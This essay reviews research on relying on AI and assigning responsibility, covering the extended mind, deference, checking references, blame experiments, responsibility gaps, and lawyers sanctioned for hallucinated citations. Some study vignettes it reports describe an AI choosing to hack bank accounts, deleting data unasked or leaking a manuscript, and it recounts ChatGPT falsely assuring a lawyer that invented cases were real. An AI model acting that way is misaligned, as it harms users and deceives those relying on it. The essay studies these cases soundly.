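Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some tools are literally part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the conditions are that the tool is reliably available and easy to use, and that its owner automatically endorses what it contains. If a chatbot met these conditions, asking whether Marta may rely on it would be as strange as asking whether she may rely on her own memory.

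Clark returned to the subject in 2025 with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes. They see a similarity between the extended-mind thesis and language models that consult a separate store of documents as they write. Their examples include a system called Digital Andy. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026), which discusses their work, cautions that using an outside resource is not enough to make it part of the thinker. Since the early debates about the notebook, critics have made a similar point, that two things can work closely together and still be separate.

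The most troublesome condition for an extended mind is automatic endorsement, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* identifies as the main way people working with AI go wrong. Someone who uses a model well consults it and judges what it gives her, so she fails the test for an extended mind.

Another difference is that Otto had believed each entry in his notebook when he wrote it down, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer every time. Rosenbaum's software apparently reworded some of his quotations while he worked on the book. If Otto's notebook had changed his addresses in this way, it would not have been much like a memory, or at least not a good one.

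*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, for a tool that expands what a person can do but doesn't require her to believe its output automatically. A person who uses an AI extender might still lose the ability it extends, become dependent on the tool, or be manipulated through it.

Calling the chatbot part of Marta's mind would not excuse her either. In that case, nobody else would have told her that ibuprofen was safe, and the mistake would be her own, as if she had misremembered a leaflet.

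The thesis works better as an argument against taking the tool away. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that an institution needs a strong justification for disrupting a system that someone actively reasons with, even if the system only supports that person's thinking and isn't part of it. It adds that users often have the best evidence about whether the system helps or harms them. Users may know best what they use it for, but the experiments give less reason to trust their view of its effects. In several experiments, people using AI became more confident without getting much better at noticing its mistakes.

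### Deferring to a better judge

When someone else is a better judge than you, you could add their opinion to your own reasons or let it replace them. Linda Zagzebski defends replacement, which philosophers call preemption. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues that believing on authority can be rational even for people who value their autonomy. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange asks whether the same holds for AI systems that outperform people in some field.

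The main argument for replacement concerns track records. Suppose an AI system is right about 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 75%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 30% of patients, and the AI will be right in three-quarters of those cases. If the doctor sometimes overrules the AI for no special reason, she will do worse than if she always followed it.

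But by the same numbers, her own opinion is still useful. The AI is right about 96% of the time when she agrees with it, but 75% of the time when she doesn't. So even a doctor who always adopts the AI's diagnosis can use her own to decide which patients need another test. This works only if she forms her opinion before reading the AI's answer, because if that answer shapes hers, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

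Lange rejects replacement for other reasons. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. The system may give no sign of uncertainty when a question is beyond it. And a doctor who adopts a verdict without an explanation gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. This last objection applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give as many reasons as anyone wants. But those reasons may not help much, since in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations did not make readers better at judging the answers.

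On Lange's alternative, the output of a proven system is a weighty reason that joins the user's own. She should normally defer, but hold back in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has a reason of her own that the system probably did not consider.

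When none of these applies, the user defers, and her own reasons count no more than they would under replacement. The difference is that she has to stay alert for exceptions, which takes some knowledge. A doctor may notice that a patient is unlike those the system was tested on. Marta could not easily have told whether her chatbot was competent to answer questions about drug interactions.

Marta could have asked a second chatbot. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* notes that two apparently reliable systems may give different answers and leave the user to resolve the conflict. Hardwig advises lay people to suspend judgment, if they can, when their experts are divided. Had Marta followed that advice, she would have gone to a pharmacist. Agreement between chatbots is less informative, because different models can fail on the same question, as three leading ones did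 with Monica's vehicle.

Lange thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks, and some way for users to detect the exceptions. In his view, carefully validated programs for reading medical images come close.

### An illustration: forty references

A claim can be safe to believe and still be unsafe to vouch for as part of a longer list. Imagine a researcher who asks an AI system for 40 references and puts them all in a report. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented too.) Then:

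chance of at least one false reference = 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

She can reasonably trust any one of the references, since it is 98% likely to be right. But the list probably contains a mistake, and she vouches for the whole list when she signs the report. If she wants to be 95% sure that every reference is right, she has to check 38 of the 40, even if her checks never miss an error. To be that sure without checking any, she would need a system that gets at most about one reference in 780 wrong.

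Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book, yet writes in the preface that some of them are surely mistaken. This admission is honest about errors that survived careful checking, but it is a poor substitute for checking, as Rosenbaum found with the disclosure in his acknowledgments.

In practice, the errors may not be independent. A model might cite famous papers accurately but make many errors on one obscure topic. The chance that the list contains a false reference would then be lower than 55%, but a list with one false reference would be more likely to contain several. Finding one invented reference is therefore a good reason to check the rest.

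Checking takes time, and not every claim is worth it. A simple rule compares the cost of a check with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

check if *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *q* is the chance that the check would expose a false claim, and *L* is the loss if the error gets through. Suppose 2% of the references are false, and looking one up costs $2 of the researcher's time and exposes 90% of the false ones. If a false reference in the published report would do $500 of damage, each check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9, so she should check them all. If she only wants something to read on the train, and a false reference would waste $10 of her time, a check saves her an expected 18 cents and she shouldn't bother.

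The result depends on whose losses go into *L*. Clifford's shipowner had insurance, so if he had counted only his own money, the rule might have justified skipping the overhaul. His mistake was leaving out the passengers. An author is in a similar position, because she pays for the checks while her readers bear much of the damage. It is also far cheaper for her to check, since 1,000 readers who each looked up the same reference would together spend $2,000 to learn what she could have found out for $2.

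Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that generative AI shifts the work of evaluation from the system to the user and makes that work easier to skip. An author who skips it passes it on to people who may reasonably assume that she has done it.

One weakness of the rule is that the user has to estimate *p*, which fluent text makes difficult because false claims read as well as true ones. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong once in 10,000 answers will apply the rule correctly and check nothing. She can get a better estimate by first checking a random sample of its answers.

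### To whom is understanding owed?

Most of these philosophers could agree that Marta should have checked the ibuprofen leaflet, because it would have taken a minute and a mistake might have caused a serious bleed. They could also agree that if she had asked a pharmacist and passed on the answer, she would have done her duty without understanding how ibuprofen affects blood clotting. Her brother Paul only needed a true answer and someone to take responsibility for it.

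The pharmacist does need to know. Marta's father may take a third medicine or have weak kidneys, and somebody has to see that the usual answer doesn't apply to him. People rely on one another for different things, and only some of those things require understanding:

| Role | What others rely on this person for | Is a reliable AI answer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative passing on advice | a true answer, with its warnings | usually, if she has good grounds to trust the source on this kind of question |
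| Author listing references | sources that exist and support the claims | no, she must look them up |
| Pharmacist | noticing the patient who is an exception | no, she must understand the reasons behind the usual answer |
| Teacher | judging whether a pupil has understood | no, she must understand the subject herself |
| Pupil | learning the subject | no, because understanding is the purpose of the exercise |

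Chen supports the teacher's row by arguing that schools exist to help people learn and to check whether they have, so a teacher who hands over both tasks has handed over much of the job. Chen also examined two AI systems that many schools use and concluded that they often put efficiency ahead of teachers' judgment.

The philosophical disagreement is sharper where a decision affects someone who can demand reasons. Suppose a program recommends fair sentences more reliably than judges do, and a judge adopts its recommendation. A reliabilist could say that the defendant is owed a fair sentence and has received one. A defender of reflective knowledge could reply that the defendant is also owed a judge who understands why the sentence is fair and can respond to his objections. They disagree about what the judge's job is, so the program's accuracy can't settle the dispute.

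Hila thinks citizens have a duty to stay informed and evaluate their sources, while Hardwig thinks a lay person who makes up her own mind on an expert question will usually do worse than one who defers to experts. Both can be right if the duty is to choose sources well, but citizens then need a way to compare sources, which a single finished AI answer doesn't provide.

A last question is whether anyone has to understand a claim for a group to know it. Hardwig's physicists could say that they knew their result as a group because, for each part of it, some member had the evidence. With AI, a group can hold a true and well-tested claim that no member understands. Reliabilists can still call this knowledge, but those who think that a knower must understand can do so only if they count the program as a member of the group.

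Understanding why a claim is true matters more for some claims than for others. A theorem with a formally checked proof stays true even if nobody understands why. Advice about warfarin can go out of date as new drugs appear and patients change, so somebody has to know why it was right in order to notice when it no longer is.

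## Whom do people credit and blame for work done with AI?

Suppose Paul gives his father the ibuprofen, and his father is hospitalized with a serious bleed. Marta explains that ChatGPT wrote the advice. Psychologists can study how Paul judges her, apart from the philosophical question of whether she was at fault. He might blame her less because a program supplied the words, or more because she relied on one. If the erosion thesis is right, knowing about the AI will change his judgment, and the most worrying change would be for him to hold no one responsible.

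### Credit takes effort, blame only carelessness

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that using AI should lower the credit a person earns for a good result but not the blame for a bad one. Credit depends on effort, skill or creativity, and someone who leaves the work to a model contributes less of all three. But carelessness is enough for blame, and people can be as careless with AI as without it.

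It can be fair to blame people for bad results without crediting them for good ones. A lifeguard who sleeps on duty deserves no praise if nobody drowns, but he deserves blame if somebody does. Likewise, an author who publishes a text without checking it deserves no credit if it is accurate, but deserves blame if it contains errors.

The asymmetry could still have bad effects. People might produce useful work that nobody can claim as an achievement. They would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it would reduce their credit without protecting them from blame.

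### Robin's blog post

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one short story about Robin, who skims a blog post and puts it online. Depending on the version, Robin had produced the post by typing a few short prompts into a standard language model, by using a personalised model trained further on Robin's own writing, or by writing it by hand with information from the internet. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

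The table shows how the average ratings changed when Robin used AI instead of writing by hand:

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| US | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model clearly lowered credit in all three countries. The only reliable changes in blame were the two increases in the UK. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison with writing by hand.

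Participants gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one even when Robin had not used AI, so the asymmetry doesn't begin with AI. What matters for the thesis is how much AI widens it:

widening = fall in credit − fall in blame

For the standard model, this is about 30 points in the UK, 30 in the US and 9 in China. These figures treat a point of credit as equal to a point of blame, though Earp and colleagues warn that the two scales may not be comparable. But the thesis also passes the simpler test, because credit fell everywhere and blame did not reliably fall anywhere.

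Nobody predicted that British participants would blame AI users more. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may trace a personalised model's errors to faults in the user's earlier writing. This cannot explain why British participants blamed users of a standard model almost as much as users of a personalised one. Perhaps they saw publishing a barely read text as a further kind of carelessness, since someone who writes a post by hand at least knows what it says.

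The personalised model restored most of the lost credit, although Robin put no more effort into the post itself. Participants who explained their ratings often mentioned Robin's earlier work and ideas. Zhang and colleagues also found that writers felt more ownership of a cover letter when the assistant imitated their style. In China, however, the difference in credit between the two models was only 5 points and could be due to chance.

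The blame ratings count against the fear that others will accept AI as an excuse. One American participant expressed the usual view: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." But the survey dates from 2023, and attitudes may have changed as more people have started using AI at work. Robin was also obviously careless, and participants rated only Robin, so they had no chance to blame the software.

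### When the software can take a share

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned of hazards. The assistant was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the responsibility of both the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been on, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, making the two about equal. Participants therefore gave the assistant more of the credit for a good outcome than of the blame for a bad one, which fits the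 asymmetry thesis. But unlike in Robin's case, they also held the human less responsible for the bad outcome.

In a follow-up with 194 people, the story involved a crash and a warning device without AI. The device did not reliably gain responsibility, and Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. However, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the device was on. The main test could not rule out chance, but the confidence interval for the fall runs from about 6 to 29 points. Some of the reduction in the driver's responsibility may come from having any warning system, with or without AI.

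In the driving study, the assistant only gave warnings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses stories in which the AI itself hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily, or neither.

When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user an average of 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The results hardly changed in a third version, in which the AI also chose the goal.

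In another experiment, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants blamed the human more, even when the AI had specifically ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that obeys as having little choice, but think a human can refuse.

Participants blamed the user less when the story included a developer who had released the AI without proper safety checks, but they blamed the AI about as much either way. Leaving the developer out of an account of an error may therefore make the user look more blameworthy.

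A similar concern with choice and control could explain the results of the legal-decision experiment in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026). As reported earlier, people held the human reviewer less responsible the more the AI did. The AI's responsibility rating rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8 out of 7 across the three versions. It exceeded the reviewer's only in the last version, where the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. Each rating averages answers about legal responsibility, blame, the duty to prevent errors and other matters, so it is hard to tell exactly which judgments changed.

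Earlier studies disagree about whether people blame humans or AI more. According to Carro and Lagnado, *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) found that people were more inclined to hold the AI responsible in everyday collaboration. Carro and Lagnado also cite a health care study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally, and one set on a farm in which people blamed a robot less than a human who had made the same decision. Differences in who chose the harmful step in each story, and who could have stopped it, might explain some of this disagreement.

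An invented quotation in a book partly resembles the hacking story. The author may have asked only for smoother prose, much as the user in that story asked only for money, and the software did something the author had not requested. But the author can read the text before publishing it, while that user had no chance to stop the harm. Robin could also review the text, and participants did not blame Robin less for using AI. Reviewing and publishing a text may therefore restore responsibility that the user would otherwise share with the software. None of these experiments tested this by varying only the opportunity to review.

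### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

People can blame an AI system, but under current American law it cannot be at fault or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether and how people reassign the system's share of the blame when they learn this.

In one study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. Jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.

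Of the 190 jurors in the main analysis, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. They differed on how independent it was. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data, reasoning that it had deleted the files without asking anybody and that the company was not directly involved. Another gave it a smaller share for leaking the manuscript, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

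The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical first verdicts on the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second verdicts were very different:

| What the juror did | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
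| gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| raised all three shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| raised the victim's and user's shares and lowered the company's | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Under the most lenient of the usual American rules, a court reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. For an injury worth $100,000, the third juror's revision would cost the victim $15,000.

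In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had assigned fault to the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both took on some of its share. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The count includes jurors who only raised everybody's share in proportion. In 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), the victim or the user gained more fault than a proportional increase would have given them. The researchers relate this to the "moral crumple zone", the idea that too much responsibility falls on the human operator nearest the machine.

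Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to the view that the fault belonged with the company, although the word "leakage" suggests it, and a juror could reasonably think the company did nothing wrong. The experiment also had no group that simply answered the same question twice, so some jurors may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the news about the AI.

The jurors later saw how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect the victim's compensation. Some learned of rules with a threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Under such rules, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not been told about it. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and called this "a small adjustment".

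Most jurors never blamed the AI, which is evidence against the idea that people readily do so. But the experiment could not test whether some jurors would have held nobody responsible, because the percentages of blame they assigned had to add up to 100.

### Does a humanlike assistant attract more blame?

If fluent language makes people imagine a speaker, it might also give them somebody to blame. Longin and colleagues looked for this effect using stories in which the assistant warned the driver either in words or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The type of warning made no difference to how responsible participants thought the assistant or the driver was.

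A spoken warning is a poor substitute for a conversation, however. In Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Deroy points out that the voice and the vibration gave the driver the same information, whereas ChatGPT gives much more. She adds that people more easily see human qualities in a system when the interaction is richer. No later experiment appears to have tested whether people assign blame differently when a fluent assistant and a terse one give the same advice.

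The mock-juror study offers an indirect test of whether people blame AI more when they think it has more mental abilities. At the end, jurors rated how capable the AI systems they use every day are of planning, self-control, and feeling pain and pleasure. Jurors who gave higher ratings assigned the AI in the cases only slightly more fault, if any. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, and both could be zero. But two-thirds of participants gave AI the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, so the ratings for feeling varied little. The jurors also rated the AI systems they use themselves, not the ones in the cases.

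Carro and Lagnado found more direct evidence that people blame actions more than words. In one experiment, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate program that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants gave the program 79 points of blame and the language model 70. The difference might have little to do with language, since people also tend to see the human who carries out a plan as more of a cause than the one who proposed it.

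The evidence is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. A humanlike manner may well matter in some situations, but the experiments have not yet shown that fluent wording shifts blame from a person to a machine.

### Judging oneself and judging others

Unlike Paul, who is judging someone else, Marta has to judge herself, and people are often better at finding excuses for themselves than for others. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,259 people on whether AI supplies such excuses.

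The most informative one used Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. Participants imagined that either they or a person called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger. In the selfish version, the person kept $8 after asking Delphi about that split. Participants judged the person's conduct on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
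| ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves less harshly than Riley when Delphi had approved, but more harshly when they had ignored its objection. AI advice can therefore either give people an excuse or take one away. When the person had shared the money equally, participants judged themselves a little more favourably than Riley, regardless of Delphi's advice. They used the AI to reduce their blame but did not give it any of their credit.

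This is almost the reverse of how observers judged Robin, who got less credit for using AI but no less blame. If both patterns are general, people who work with AI will often disagree with others about how much credit and blame they deserve. An author will feel that a good book is her own and that an error is partly the software's, while her readers will give her less credit for the book and full blame for the error. But the two studies used very different stories, and nobody appears to have tested both kinds of judgment in one experiment about writing.

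Another experiment by Dong and Bocian was about a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. People again judged themselves less harshly, but by only 3.4 points out of 100. The analysis treated several ratings from each person as independent, which makes such a small difference look more certain than it is.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people may take on *more* responsibility when they work with AI. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants, used stories about a human at a bank who worked with either an AI system or another human. The team made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but the stories did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants rated the first human's responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100.

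In every study, participants held the human more responsible, by 7 to 14 points, when the other member was an AI. This was also true when they imagined themselves in the job. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing AI as less free to decide what it does. In one study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for just under half of the effect. How much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain it. None of the studies was preregistered, so they deserve somewhat less confidence than studies that were.

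Their last study allows a direct comparison between self and others:

| Who had the job | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| someone else | 64 | 55 |
| the participant | 56 | 45 |

People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to somebody else. The gap was about 8 points with an AI teammate and 10 with a human one, so people excused themselves no more when working with an AI than when working with a person.

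This counts against the idea that people are especially ready to pass their responsibility to a machine. Nobody in the stories worked alone, so it doesn't show that people feel as responsible when working with AI as when working alone. In *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in which people who did a task alongside a virtual agent reported feeling less responsible for the outcome, although their brain activity suggested that they were tracking their own actions more closely.

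Working with any partner may make people feel less responsible, and an AI may have less of this effect than another human. That would fit most of these results, including Ren's, in which students blamed the AI for more of their mistakes when they had not first answered questions about its advice. This would be a familiar effect of sharing work, and fluent text would not be needed to explain it.

### "The LLM said so"

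People in these experiments mostly judged invented events, whereas doctors who use AI have to justify real decisions to patients and colleagues. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors in Germany training as general practitioners. All 17 used AI, 15 of them at least several times a week. They most often used it to suggest diagnoses they might have missed.

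The trainees broadly agreed that a doctor cannot pass medical responsibility to a language model, and they rejected "The LLM said so" as a justification for a decision. Yet they also described feeling relieved, because an outside opinion made a decision seem easier even though they knew their professional responsibility was unchanged. Several thought this feeling could be misleading.

Eleven trainees said that responsibility stays with the doctor, and seven said that AI might make doctors feel less responsible. Five trainees said both. This is some evidence that people can feel less answerable while their views about accountability stay the same, as the erosion thesis predicts. But it is only suggestive, because the trainees were partly worrying about doctors in general. One said, "It could be that you feel less responsible as a doctor," which describes a possibility rather than the trainee's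 own experience. The trainees may also have wanted to sound responsible to the interviewer, who was a doctor in the same kind of training.

Whether the relief does harm depends on whether it leads doctors to check less. Most of the trainees had noticed false or invented content in AI answers, and 12 said they compared answers with guidelines or other standard sources. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. One trainee said that general practitioners often work as "lone wolves" and, without a colleague to consult, are more tempted to accept an answer about something they don't know.

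Another trainee said that for responsibility to actually be shared with the AI, and not just feel shared, the manufacturer would have to say that an answer was 99% likely to be correct and accept legal responsibility for it.

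## Who must answer when a claim made with AI proves false?

If manufacturers accepted legal responsibility for their models' answers, as that trainee suggested, anyone harmed by a false answer would know where to complain. Without that commitment, courts, professional bodies and clients have had to work out who is responsible. Some philosophers doubt that there is always someone they could fairly hold responsible.

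### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He started from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer specifies in a manual what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as the manual describes. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

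A machine that learns upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner never told it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its own program since installation. An engineer could not have found the fault by reading the program, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers rather than as rules a person can inspect.

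Matthias rejects two obvious solutions. The first is to have an expert check the machine's decisions, but he objects that people often want the machine because no expert is available. For example, one program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. The second is for manufacturers to publish error rates. Matthias replies that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors, so an error rate doesn't establish who is responsible when an error occurs.

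A language model seems to fit his argument. Nobody at an AI company chose, or could have predicted, the words that Rosenbaum's book attributed to Kara Swisher.

### Does the gap exist for false text?

A lift acts as soon as it reaches a decision, whereas a false quotation in a draft does no harm until somebody believes it or passes it on. An author therefore has a kind of control that the lift's owner lacked, because she can decide what to publish even though she can't control what the model writes.

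She doesn't need to foresee the particular error, either, only to know that the software sometimes invents things. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer who knows such a figure has a good reason to open every case before she cites it. An error rate can help us judge how much care someone should have taken, though Matthias is right that it doesn't identify who is responsible for an error.

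Checking AI text also doesn't usually defeat the purpose of using the tool, whereas checking the cancer program would. Looking up a quotation takes much less time than writing the chapter around it. Matthias's objection is stronger when someone asks for a summary of 5,000 pages because she has no time to read them.

The philosopher Peter Königs gives a more general reply in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022). He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, and makes no effort to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its unpredictability does not excuse her, and if anything it gave her a reason to be more careful. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges people who believe in such gaps to say when that happens. By this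 standard, most false claims made with AI leave no gap, because somebody could easily have checked them and didn't.

Developers are further from the error. The usual argument for blaming them is that they know how to make a model less error-prone, so they are negligent if they take no precautions against foreseeable errors. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, object that nobody can sort a neural network's outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, because training starts from random numbers, presents examples in random order and settles on one of an enormous number of possible solutions. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that developers must be responsible for every harmful output or for none. They don't think AI created this dilemma, since they consider human actions just as hard to foresee.

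Their objection uses a stricter test of foreseeability than negligence requires, because it counts an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. But a driver who reads a message on the motorway is negligent even though she probably won't crash on that occasion. The legal principle they quote also concerns whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable. A developer can't foresee that a model will generate a false accusation of bombing against a particular person, but can foresee that it will sometimes generate false accusations. That is enough to require reasonable precautions, but not to make the developer responsible for every strange thing the model writes.

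A gap in responsibility could remain when everyone took reasonable care and a false claim still got through. Königs points out that a duty to compensate someone is different from deserving blame, and that it might be fair to make people pay for damage that was not their fault. Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss a related argument, that developers who profit from a model's good outputs should also answer for the bad ones. Making a profit isn't careless, so this is a poor argument for blaming developers, but it is a better one for making them pay compensation.

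*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether certain people could also close the gap just by declaring that they take responsibility for harm caused by AI. This is roughly what the trainee wanted manufacturers to do.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is the moral crumple zone, which came up in the mock-juror study. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a machine takes the blame for its failure, which protects the machine and the reputation of whoever built it.

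One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

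Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading information, and the managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Any account that covered only the control room left out the designers and managers.

A company can easily create a moral crumple zone for text. Suppose an insurer has AI draft 200 letters a day and employs one person to approve them. In an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each letter. If checking a letter properly takes ten minutes, she can check only 48. She approves the other 152 without a proper check, and if one contains a serious error, she will be on record as having approved it.

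In *Errors Invented by AI Bring Liability for Not Verifying*, a column for the news site iNews24, the South Korean lawyer Jeong (2026) argues that a token approval in such an arrangement makes a breach of duty clearer, because it leaves the appearance of a review that never took place. Jeong advises companies to define who checks what against which source, and to give that person real power to reject a text or stop the process. This advice would help the woman at the insurer if a court treats the breach as the company's and not hers.

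Unlike her, most lawyers who file invented cases chose to use the tool, had access to the databases and decided for themselves when to file.

### Lawyers and a blogger

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers and their firm submitted a brief that cited six fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. Jeong recounts that the lawyer who used ChatGPT had asked it whether the cases were real. The answer was that they were and that he could find them in Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases, but he did not look there.

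In his June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate. He imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023), he also ordered the lawyers to notify their client and every judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion.

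Castel penalised the lawyers for bad faith, not just carelessness, because they had consciously avoided the truth and then made misleading statements to the court. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* quotes his remark that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after the first questions about the citations.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of similar decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to an analysis by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated content, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Some cases ended with just a warning.

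Vaquill counted 885 American cases that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 led to a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' cases with a sum recorded in the database, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, though these figures include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties.

Courts outside the United States have also imposed large sums. In June 2026, an Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial law society $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). AI can also invent material other than case law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction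 appeal*).

As in *Mata*, penalties often depend on what lawyers do once somebody notices the error. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern and was suspended for a year and a day, though the court put most of the suspension on hold. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the state bar for what the Law360 Pulse headline *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* calls his "unapologetic" use of AI.

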